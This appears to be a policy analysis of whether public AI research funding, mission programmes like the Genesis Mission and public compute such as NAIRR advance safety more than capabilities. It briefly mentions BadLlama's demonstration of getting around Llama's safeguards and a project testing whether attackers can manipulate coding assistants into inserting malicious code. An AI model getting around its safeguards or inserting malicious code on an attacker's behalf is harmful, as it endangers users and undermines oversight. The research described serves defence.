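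These models also assume that companies choose deliberately along a frontier. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* warns that this describes only some decisions. In others, the usefulness lost to a safety measure may explain less than half of whether the measure is politically feasible. The post also notes that companies can compensate in the other direction, since a reasonable developer will use part of a capability gain to improve safety when more usefulness brings diminishing returns. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a related model to study the price of computing power.

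### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that the safety-performance model omits the possibility that safety work may lead researchers to new technologies that push out the performance boundary. Even careless companies would then have room to increase performance, although they would probably compensate less than companies that started far below the boundary.

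The main historical case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer asks people which of two answers from a language model they prefer. The developer then trains a second model to predict these preferences, and trains the first model to give answers the second scores highly. The method is useful for goals that are hard to write down precisely, such as being helpful.

Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. His aim was alignment, or making AI do what people want. He hoped to get a simple method working, see where it failed and develop better ones, such as having AI systems help the human judges. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano's team then refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and colleagues built it into products. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT,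 which the bank UBS estimated had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch.

Christiano defends RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano argues that researchers learn more about hard alignment problems after building a basic solution. Several more ambitious proposals use the same components, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Christiano also thinks the commercial effect was small, because training on good examples worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF once they needed it. Holding RLHF back might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt change afterwards. Christiano's "wild guess" is that their own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

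A critic in the comments replied that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect like adding $10 billion to AI investment. The critic credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but the critic was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion, of which $10 billion is only 2–5%. Christiano then guessed that OpenAI would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks if it had not released ChatGPT. The critic guessed eight to 16 weeks, partly because much of the new money would go directly towards building general AI.

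In the narrow 2026 case, $100 million of research with typical spillover brought capabilities forward by about two hours. Even the low estimate, three days, is about 36 times as long. The AI field was much smaller before 2020, so the same work would speed it up less today. Still, RLHF looks like one of the rare ideas that account for most spillover.

It is unclear how much sooner RLHF arrived because of the alignment researchers. The critic noted that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, which suggests that competitors were not about to build one. The critic excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. But Christiano noted that OpenAI's last model before RLHF, trained on highly rated answers, was only modestly worse than its successor. ChatGPT also had a convenient chat interface and was free to use.

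Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in early 2023. Commenters guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic took this as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF could not produce a viable product. Others blamed poor training, because earlier models without RLHF had not repeated themselves as Sydney did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF. RLHF would almost certainly have arrived anyway, but the evidence doesn't show whether it would have taken months or years longer.

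Another commenter argued, more harshly, that the alignment work achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has value, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His answer seems right, but the work still gave products a head start as well as safety.

The head start from early RLHF research helped safety less than Christiano had hoped. Much of the follow-up research failed on the models available at the time, and Christiano had underestimated the model size it needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for companies to develop RLHF. This makes it doubtful that early RLHF research advanced safety more than capabilities, though it does not show that the research did net harm.

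### Whether any technical work is safe in itself

David Krueger describes the general danger in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and companies then have a huge incentive to deploy it. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger".

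Andrew Critch argues that the safety of any technical advance in AI depends on how people use it. An AI that obeys its user can help that user build a dangerous AI, and so can one that only makes true statements. Tools for understanding a model can also help its developer build the next one faster. According to Critch, safety and alignment advances almost always speed up AI development, because a company that can make AI do what it wants finishes products and internal tools sooner. Critch does not think faster development is always bad, since delay could let computing power accumulate and make a later jump more sudden. Critch advises researchers to work out who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them.

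Critch's argument is a good one against funding a project just because it has "safety" in its title, but projects can still differ in how much they help. One commenter replied that no ball bearing is a perfect sphere either, and that the approximation only has to be good enough. Another argued that making AI obey people helps on balance if an AI that escapes control is much more dangerous than one that obeys the wrong people. Critch's examples show that obedience can do harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefit.

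*Safetywashing* (2024) distinguishes safety problems that disappear as models become more capable from those that persist or get worse. Work on the first kind may only give companies early what they would get from larger models anyway. The paper therefore recommends work on properties and methods that improve safety independently of scale.

Publishing research can also change its effect. One commenter praised BadLlama, a public demonstration involving the safeguards on Meta's Llama model, for strengthening safety culture. Another replied that if a shady company kept the same findings private, they could help it get around those safeguards. A funder can influence publication through grant terms, which is easier than predicting every later use of an idea.

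### Standards, audits and procurement

If a funder only publishes a safety method, companies decide what to do with it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a forum post, argues that cautious labs will adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless labs ignore them and take the lead. The post describes the claim that safeguards slow labs down as one of its weakest steps. That claim is more plausible for long tests before a release than for a method that barely reduces performance.

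In the two-firm example, a rule has to limit what the firms build with the new method, because both already use it and requiring it would achieve nothing. Suppose a regulator bans any system with more than a 2% chance of causing a disaster. After the breakthrough that halves the risks, the bold system still has a 10% risk, so both firms must stay cautious, and the total risk is 2% instead of 19%. After the 90% breakthrough, the bold system just meets the limit, so both firms can build it and again use up the whole safety gain. The regulator would have to tighten the limit to 0.2% to bring the total risk down to 0.4%. Both firms would also be better off, because each would expect 49.4 instead of 44.1.

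Companies might therefore welcome a common limit that none of them would accept alone, Bueno de Mesquita says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The article also reports that in the new model, if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors respond by slowing down too.

Two theoretical studies of the AI supply chain suggest that a safety standard that includes the developer of a general model looks sensible. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines a developer and the specialists who adapt its model for particular uses. A weak standard for the specialists alone can make the final products less safe, because the developer can cut its own safety work and rely on the specialists to reach the minimum. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance together.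 *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which includes competing specialists and more detailed bargaining, does not find this backfiring effect. Instead, a minimum safety level raises safety investment whether it applies to the developer or the specialists, although a strict one lowers profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy covers everyday failures such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, so the result may not hold for catastrophes.

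Regulators cannot directly measure a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, so real standards would have to rely on tests and required safeguards, with outside auditors to check them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring frontier AI companies to insure against catastrophic risks, so that insurers would enforce minimum safeguards. Unlike the companies, insurers do not have to choose between safety research and faster products.

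A government can also set conditions when it buys AI, possibly sooner than it could pass a law. These conditions bind only the companies that want the contract, and even those companies could sell a riskier system to other customers. The conditions would work best when the government is a large customer or when other buyers copy its requirements.

A research agency seldom writes safety rules, but it can fund the tests those rules need. If two proposals offer equally good safety methods, the agency should prefer the one that also develops a test an outside auditor can run, especially if a regulator or public buyer has agreed to use it.

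## General AI research and AI for government missions

Governments spend much more on general AI research and AI for their own missions than on AI safety. General research has produced some of the main ideas behind today's strongest AI systems. AI for government missions is usually narrower, and a few of those missions could reduce serious risks.

### How general research became capabilities

*Innovation Lightbulb*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits federal funding with helping to produce the first AI program in the 1950s, the first chatbot in the 1960s and rule-based systems for medical diagnosis in the 1970s. Two later cases are easier to trace from the grant to a capability that companies now sell.

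The first is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. In 1977 the US Air Force began funding a project at the University of Massachusetts to test the theory of Harry Klopf, an Air Force researcher, that brain cells act as if they seek pleasure. Andrew Barto joined the project that year and Richard Sutton soon afterwards. They turned the theory into general learning algorithms, later with NSF support. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro at IBM used one of the algorithms in a program that played backgammon almost as well as the best humans. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined reinforcement learning with neural networks, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, 39 years after the Air Force funding began. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) belongs to the same family of methods.

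Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, were out of fashion in 2004. That year Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which has both public and private funders, to back a small neural network programme. It reportedly started with less than $400,000. The programme brought together researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Technology companies began competing for neural network researchers, and nearly all leading AI systems now use neural networks.

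CIFAR's $400,000 paid for only part of this. Hinton's team also needed more than a million labelled photographs that other researchers had collected, and graphics chips that Nvidia had designed for video games. The Air Force likewise paid for only the first step towards AlphaGo.

Much larger programmes have achieved less than their funders planned. From 1983 to 1993 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing. DARPA wanted a driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. All three needed more intelligent machines than researchers managed to build. The programme advanced parallel computing, and Carnegie Mellon University used some of the money to build self-driving vans. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent roughly $400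 million between 1982 and 1992 on computers specialized for logical reasoning, but cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them.

Strategic Computing cost about 2,500 times as much as the start of CIFAR's programme. The comparison shows that the size of a general research programme is a poor guide to its effect on capabilities. It doesn't prove that small programmes work better, because people remember the small programmes that succeeded and forget most of the others. The official with $100 million would be buying a small chance of a very large effect, and the two successes here had no particular connection with safety when they began.

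### Whether the same thing could happen now

Hinton and Barto worked when few companies would pay for such research, but in 2024 private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion. The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS. A national commission had recommended in 2021 that this funding reach $32 billion by fiscal 2026.

This gap probably reduces how much most general research grants add to what would happen without them. If a university group proposes a better way to train language models, several companies may already be testing something similar with far more compute. A grant for the same work would then add little to capabilities or to anything else.

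The exception is research that companies consider unpromising, as most considered neural networks in 2004. A funder seeking high additionality will tend to pick these ideas. Most will fail, but one that works could affect the whole field, and it would spread faster than reinforcement learning did because AI companies now have the staff, chips and money to try a published method immediately. The spillover multiplier *m* could therefore be higher for a successful idea today than it was in 1977.

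CSIS argues that public and private research complement each other, because agencies fund early ideas that any company can use and companies turn them into products. It counts interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy among the subjects that benefit society more than any single company. That wider benefit is a good reason for public funding of those subjects, but a weaker reason to fund more of the general research that companies already do.

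### How public research attracts private research

A grant could also affect capabilities by changing how much companies spend on research. They might cut their own research because the government is doing it, which economists call crowding out. Or they might spend more because public research has given them something to build on.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, examined how government-funded R&D affects private R&D, using data on industries in OECD countries, most of which are wealthy, and on individual firms in France. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The economists therefore used changes in defence R&D, which often follow wars and threats, to predict how much funding each industry would gain. A 10% rise in government-funded R&D led to a 5–6% rise in privately funded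 R&D, and the extra private research also raised productivity.

Private R&D in the same industry rose in other countries too. If AI follows this pattern, an American grant for general methods would speed up foreign labs as well as American ones.

For civilian grants, the best evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) traced NIH spending to the private patents that built on it. They relied on quirks in NIH peer review rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their commercial promise. An extra $10 million in funding produced a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents.

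In *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, Ouellette (2018) considers the effect on patents and the lack of measurable crowding-out to be the more precise results. The patents' value to society is less certain. Companies may use research they never cite, and a patent may cite a paper that had no real influence on it.

Calling a grant "basic" does not seem to keep companies from using its results. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) summarizes a study in which Azoulay, Li and Sampat reviewed more than 365,000 NIH grants and found that basic and applied projects did not differ significantly in how often they helped to generate patents.

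Neither estimate applies directly to AI. If a 10% increase in the $3.3 billion of public funding raised the $109 billion of private investment by 5–6%, then $330 million of public money would bring in $5.5–6.5 billion. That is 17 to 20 private dollars for each public one, which is hard to believe. The defence estimate is an average across industries, and few of them have as much private spending relative to public spending as AI does.

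Even a much smaller effect could reverse the conclusion about a grant. The earlier example of a general methods grant, with a tenth of its results serving safety, broke even at an *m* of about 1 on the narrow 2026 figures. If each dollar of additional research also attracted 50 cents of private capability spending, the break-even *m* would fall to about 0.5. A safety grant could also attract private safety spending, which would make it look better. Neither study separates private safety spending from private capability spending.

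In October 2026 NSF announced an Office of Metascience to study how researchers respond to new ways of reviewing and funding projects. The office could compare AI proposals that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly lost, and record which ones led to research that companies later used.

### Why mission AI might stay narrow

A model that predicts water levels can't write software or plan a cyberattack. Its developers train it on river and rainfall measurements and judge it by its predictions. Improving it gives an AI company little that would help with a chatbot. Many government missions also need specialized models. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, notes that general language models will not be enough for the Department of Energy's plans.

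The case is weaker when a mission produces something that other AI developers can use, such as new methods, data, infrastructure, or demand for AI products.

Researchers at the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Energy, which have worked together since 2016, trained models on 1.7 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) from clinical records. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, the models use energy efficiently and can handle more than a million tokens at once. The records are about veterans' health, but a new and better way to handle long texts would be useful to almost any developer of language models.

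Data can have large effects without helping general AI much. The Protein Data Bank began as a repository of protein structures at Brookhaven National Laboratory. DeepMind later trained AlphaFold on it and made great progress in predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is extremely capable in one area of biology, and data that cover one subject may typically produce such specialized systems. A platform that combines data from many sciences with supercomputers and AI agents is less likely to stay narrow.

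Companies invest more when they know somebody will buy the product, so an agency that promises to buy a specialized model for inspecting bridges gives developers a reason to build one. But if the agency promises to buy whatever model does best on a broad range of scientific tasks, the money may go to the company with the strongest general model and help pay for the next one.

### DARPA's driverless vehicle races

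DARPA's vehicle races are a useful test because all three effects occurred in them. In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over a course of about 140 miles in the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and Carnegie Mellon's went the farthest, at a little over seven miles. In the October 2005 race, which had a $2 million prize, five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford's Stanley was the fastest. For the 2007 race, DARPA built a course on a closed air force base where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other cars. Six vehicles finished. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million, and the second- and third-place teams shared $1.5 million.

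The teams did invent new methods. Stanley used lasers to identify safe ground just ahead. A program then learned what that ground looked like on camera and searched for similar ground farther away, which let the car drive faster. The races also led to better equipment. David Hall, who had competed in the desert, developed a spinning laser sensor that most finishers used in 2007.

Demand came from Google, which started its self-driving car project in 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. The project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis. This was a remarkable effect on one industry for the $5.5 million DARPA paid out in prizes, although DARPA also supported some teams directly and many relied on sponsors.

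The effect on general AI was much smaller. It is hard to name a method from the races that today's language models depend on. Some of the most important ideas moved from general AI research to driverless cars. After 2012, driverless car developers adopted the neural networks that researchers had improved for recognizing photographs. The races therefore support the view that mission AI can stay narrow even when it succeeds commercially. But they set a very specific task, and none of the teams had a general-purpose model to improve.

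### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is much broader. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) instructs the Department of Energy to provide supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI agents, robotic laboratories and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) for different sciences. One of its stated aims is a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization".

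The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the July 2026 pledge as a mix of research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities from more than 15 agencies. The Department of Defense expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, according to the American Institute of Physics' science policy newsletter, *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). If the pledge includes both amounts, defence accounts for about 30% of it. The $1.3 billion depends on a budget that Congress had not yet passed.

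The first awards went to 278 projects, whose participants include 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. One project on AI and nuclear energy receives $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the total, and the others average less than $1 million each. In October, the Department of Energy added 12 larger projects worth $159 million (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One will simulate a fusion device, another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for training AI models, and a third will use AI to design microchips for space and other extreme conditions.

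In October, 11 industry partners also committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Nvidia accounts for $1 billion, AMD for $500 million and OpenAI for $200 million. Large teams applying for one set of awards had to include a private partner.

According to IFP, members of the mission's consortium get access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure in return. IFP wants the agreements to let public scientists use private resources, and warns against just handing data or expertise to industry. For a funder concerned about capabilities, the details of these agreements may matter more than the $2.4 billion. A company gains little for its general models if it can use the data only for a fusion project, but it may gain a lot if it can train its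 next model on them.

#### How much the pledge could add to capabilities

If the government spent an extra $5 billion in one year, and a tenth of it advanced general capabilities as much as ordinary capability spending does, the spending would bring AI progress forward by about four and a half days on the narrow 2026 figures, or about six hours on the broad figures.

The true effect could be smaller, because much of the money is not new. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, Kovac reports. Before the July pledge, IFP found that most of the department's Genesis funding came from its regular budget and that the original 26 challenges drew largely on existing projects. Some of this work would presumably have continued under another name. But the first awards drew more than 5,000 applications for 278 places, according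 to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. At least some of the winners probably could not have found the money elsewhere.

The effect also depends on what the money replaces. If an agency moves $10 million from ordinary chemistry to AI for chemistry, AI research grows. If it moves the money from general machine learning to AI for chemistry, it could slow progress in general capabilities. Both shifts could happen within NSF. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* lists AI research, data and automated experiments among the agency's contributions to the mission.

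The true effect could also be larger if one of the projects improves AI development itself. The mission's challenges include data centres and microelectronics, and the White House says the microelectronics work should produce more efficient chips for AI computing. Cheaper or faster chips help almost every AI developer. Brookhaven Lab also plans to advance "core AI science and technology", including AI that controls physical machines. These mission projects are closer to general research than to work on a weather model.

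#### What it spends on safety

The executive order contains rules on cybersecurity, classified information, export controls and user vetting, which could prevent thefts and leaks. The order does not call for research on whether the mission's AI agents behave safely, and the annual report it requires covers scientific results, partnerships and platform use.

The mission now has 33 challenges, none of which is about AI safety. The closest is software understanding, which aims to verify what programs will do in all conditions. Brookhaven also mentions "secure AI", though security against intruders is only part of safety.

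The agencies could add a safety component to the mission fairly cheaply. One percent of the pledge would be $50 million, about as much as the highest estimate above for trustworthy AI in NSF's computing directorate. That money could go to testing the agents that will run laboratories and design experiments. Scientists would need much of this testing anyway before they could rely on the agents, so how much the funding adds depends on whether it covers dangers that the project teams would otherwise ignore.

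### Choosing missions that reduce risk

Some missions may be worth funding because they make AI more capable at a particular task. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues this in a work-in-progress note, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which applies differential technological development to AI capabilities.

The note gives five examples of helpful capabilities:

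- forecasting, including which AI capabilities will arrive soon;
- policy analysis and advice;
- help with ethical questions;
- finding trades or treaties that benefit all sides;
- teaching decision-makers and the public about new technologies quickly.

Forethought would like AI to become extremely good at these tasks before more general or dangerous systems arrive, as AI became superhuman at chess and Go. If AI speeds up technological change, people will have less time to respond to each development, and better forecasts and advice could help them keep up. Governments could fund such tools through grants and prizes, build them directly, or use advance market commitments, in which a government promises to pay a certain amount for a product that doesn't exist yet if it passes an agreed test.

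The proposal's other half would restrict dangerous capabilities by giving an international project a monopoly on very large training runs intended to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Forethought considers AI research the most worrying capability, because AI that improves AI could make progress extremely fast. A national funding agency can't create such a monopoly, but it can avoid paying for the capabilities the monopoly would cover. By this standard, the microelectronics challenge deserves more scrutiny than the ones on water or nuclear cleanup.

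Paying for forecasts or policy advice may reward capabilities, because the easiest way to win a forecasting prize may be to build a stronger general model. A funder could reduce this problem by paying for things a stronger model would not supply, such as a record of past forecasts and their accuracy, or a system that officials can use with confidential data. Public funding would also add more in some of these areas than in others. Banks and investors already want better forecasts, but few companies would pay for a tool that finds acceptable treaty terms.

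The Genesis Mission includes work on biological threats, insecure software and nuclear dangers. These projects would be defensive technologies in Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, since they could limit the damage from misused AI without changing the AI. None of the mission's 33 challenges is about forecasting political events or AI progress.

### The test of dual use

Almost all of these tools can be used for both protection and attack. A helpful test is whether it would be good if a rival had the tool too, though Forethought's note suggests this test only for some capabilities. An AI that finds mutually beneficial treaties passes, because both sides gain from a better treaty.

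The table applies the question to five challenges that the Department of Energy describes. The last column is a judgement about likely uses and does not come from the department.

| Challenge | What the tools would do | If a rival or criminal had them |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | Detect new pathogens early, screen DNA orders and trace the source of an outbreak | Detection is mostly harmless, but models of how pathogens behave could help somebody design one |
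| Software understanding | Work out what unfamiliar programs do and find dangerous faults | They could find faults to exploit |
| Nuclear proliferation | Combine satellite images, sensors and intelligence to find secret weapons programmes | They could help check an agreement, or help select targets |
| Nuclear emergencies | Cut the time from detection to response from days to hours | Emergency teams could use them safely, but errors could mislead leaders in a crisis |
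| Weapon design | Cut the development of weapon components from years to months | Both sides could build new weapons faster |

Among government missions, early detection of pathogens is where funding AI research most favors safety over capabilities. An attacker gains little from knowing how to monitor wastewater, and every country benefits when another stops an outbreak. A funder could support detection research openly while limiting access to any model that predicts what makes a pathogen dangerous.

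Weapon design is the worst of these challenges for safety, and nothing in it makes AI systems themselves safer. The department argues that adversaries are speeding up their own programmes and that the United States cannot risk falling behind. A stronger deterrent might prevent a war, but if both sides reason this way, both will develop weapons faster.

Software understanding is the hardest to judge. The department describes critical systems that run on software nobody can fully verify, and reports expert estimates that mature tools would improve analysis by a factor of 10 to 100. AI could cut the time to build these tools from decades to years. A hospital or power company could use the tools to repair faults before an attack. But they would also recover the meaning of firmware (a device's built-in software) without its original code, which is what an attacker needs to find a way in.

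Whether attackers or defenders benefit more could depend on who gets access first. In Clancy's model, described earlier, defenders have the advantage when large organizations get a new capability years before small groups do. Defenders gain if government analysts have the tools first and software makers repair the faults quickly. They gain less if criminals get similar tools within months, or if hospitals leave old equipment unrepaired for years. Grants for software analysis should therefore also fund repairs, which interest researchers less but are much less useful to attackers.

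Forethought acknowledges a related weakness in its own proposal. Other people may be able to give a permitted model a prohibited capability, for instance through further training. Forethought also accepts that the rules might miss some dangerous capabilities. A reader commented that even "AI that can do AI research" would be difficult to define. Forethought still thinks the helpful capabilities could be worth a small increase in the danger.

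That trade is easier to defend for a tool that an agency keeps on its own computers than for a model that anyone can download and retrain. The agency can publish warnings about a new pathogen or repairs for a faulty program without publishing the model that found them. But outside researchers then can't check the model, and other countries can't use it to protect themselves. These drawbacks may well be too great for early detection of pathogens, but probably not for tools that find faults in the software of power stations.

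## Publicly funded computing power

Few universities can afford the chips that AI companies use, so several governments provide computing power for researchers to share. The same chips can train a stronger model or test an existing one for dangerous behaviour, so whether this funding advances safety more than capabilities depends on which projects get time on them.

### What the programmes provide

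The main US programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. It has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the application process and terms. Researchers based in the United States can apply if their project has an AI component. They send a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. Successful applicants have 12 months to use the resources and must make their results openly available.

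The NAIRR pilot offers datasets, supercomputer time, cloud computing credits, and access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies contribute voluntarily, and in January 2026 the pilot's cloud services from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were on pause. The pilot is gradually becoming permanent. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run its new operations centre. A bill to establish NAIRR in law passed a House committee in 2024, and its supporters reintroduced it in 2025.

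In July 2026 NSF invited proposals for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, with a budget of about $100 million, the same as the official's in the opening example. According to NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), NSF pays for coordination, technical staff and training, while universities, states, companies and philanthropies must pay for the computing themselves. NSF expects to make about ten awards of $4–12 million each. The first proposals were due on November 4.

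The UK's AI Research Resource serves academia, industry and the public sector. Its first stage cost £250 million and centred on two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). The government has promised more than £1 billion to make the resource 20 times as large by 2030. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*.

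### Public and private capacity

AI computing power is often measured in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. Dahan and colleagues' list includes 1,360 H100-generation chips, spread over five supercomputers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre and puts Huawei's Horinger site in China at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 should have about 1.16 million.

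| Computing resource | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, H100-generation chips, January 2026 | 1,360 |
| NAIRR pilot, initial systems, April 2024 | 5,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | 1,160,000 |
| OpenAI, all data centres | 1,700,000 |

Colossus 2 has about 850 times the capacity of the NAIRR pilot's H100-generation chips. The pilot also has older chips, specialized processors and cloud credits, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

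The 2024 estimate comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Summit, an ageing supercomputer, supplied 87.5% of the estimated capacity. It was due to close in October 2024 and is no longer on the pilot's list. Even with Summit, the computing time set aside for AI projects was enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not one like GPT-4, and no single project could have had all of it.

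In August 2024, the largest private data centre had 16 times the pilot's original capacity. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest private data centre has since doubled every seven months. At that rate it grows twentyfold in about two and a half years, so even the UK's expansion may not keep up.

Individual awards are tiny by the standards of AI companies. New York University's engineering school announced that one of its researchers would receive 50,000 chip-hours on the Delta supercomputer. Colossus 2 could do that much computing in under three minutes, even if Delta's chips were as fast as H100s.

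Public computing capacity is also small compared with what a single company uses for safety research. If half of OpenAI's compute goes to research and 6% of that to safety, as assumed earlier, its safety researchers have about 51,000 H100-equivalents. Devoting all of NAIRR's H100-generation chips to safety would add less than 3% to that total. The case for public compute therefore depends on what outside researchers can do differently, such as studying problems that companies neglect or publishing results that embarrass them.

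Modest sums make a large difference to those researchers. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, including the site. At that price, $100 million would nearly double NAIRR's stock of H100-generation chips, and the addition would equal 0.1% of Colossus 2's computing power. The money may well buy more computing power if spent on Nvidia's chips rather than Huawei's.

The gigafactories, by contrast, could provide enough computing power to help a company trying to catch up with the leading labs. Assuming the same costs, and treating a euro as a dollar, €30 billion would buy about 380,000 H100-equivalents, a third of what Colossus 2 has now.

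### What researchers use it for

NAIRR's first call was for projects on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", MeriTalk reports. The 35 projects selected included work on language model safety and on synthetic data for privacy, as well as a model for aquatic sciences and a system for identifying agricultural pests, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. It is hard to see how the last two make AI less likely to cause serious harm, though they may be good projects.

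By January 2026, one of the pilot's six focus areas covered both interpretability, security and trust and AI methods for scientific discovery. The hubs have less to do with safety. NSF will judge them by measures such as scientific output, new technologies, trained students and equipment use, and none of the measures concerns AI safety.

NSF's two-year summary of the pilot doesn't report what share of the computing went to safety research. Two of the five projects it highlights are clearly relevant to safety. One team tested whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code, and another is building a service for examining the internal computations of large language models. The other three projects concern crop pests, planning radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and an AI's ability to untie simulated knots. NSF presumably chose the five to show variety,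 so two in five is not a reliable estimate of safety's share of the computing.

NSF charts the pilot's computing time by scientific category. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) includes such a chart from when the pilot had about 350 approved projects. These categories don't separate safety from capabilities research, since a computer science project could involve either or both. A better estimate would take fairly little work, because the pilot's website lists each project with its lead researcher and allocation. Analysts could sort the projects by hand, as the Federation of American Scientists did with NSF grants, and weight them by computing time.

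### Cheaper compute for competing developers

Jensen and colleagues model what happens when compute becomes cheaper for developers who are racing each other. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. As in the two-firm example, relative performance decides each developer's chance of winning, and a disaster hurts everyone. Performance and safety depend on compute as follows:

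performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^*β*

odds of safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^*α* / performance^*θ*

The odds of safety are the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of research are, while *α* and *β* measure how quickly their results grow with compute. *θ* measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system gets stronger.

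If cheaper compute leads a developer to double the compute it uses for both safety and capabilities research, the odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*), so they improve only if *α* is larger than *θβ*. For example, with *α* = *β* = 0.5 and a starting chance of safety of 90%, doubling the compute raises the chance to about 91.5% if *θ* is 0.5. If *θ* is 2, the chance falls to about 86.4%, because the stronger system creates more danger than the extra safety research removes. When developers are identical, the same condition determines whether a lower price makes the whole race safer.

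Nobody has good estimates of these values. The paper cites some evidence that safety improves steadily with compute on particular benchmarks, but notes that there is far less research on this than on performance. *θ* could even be negative in markets where only safe products sell, which may be true of driverless cars.

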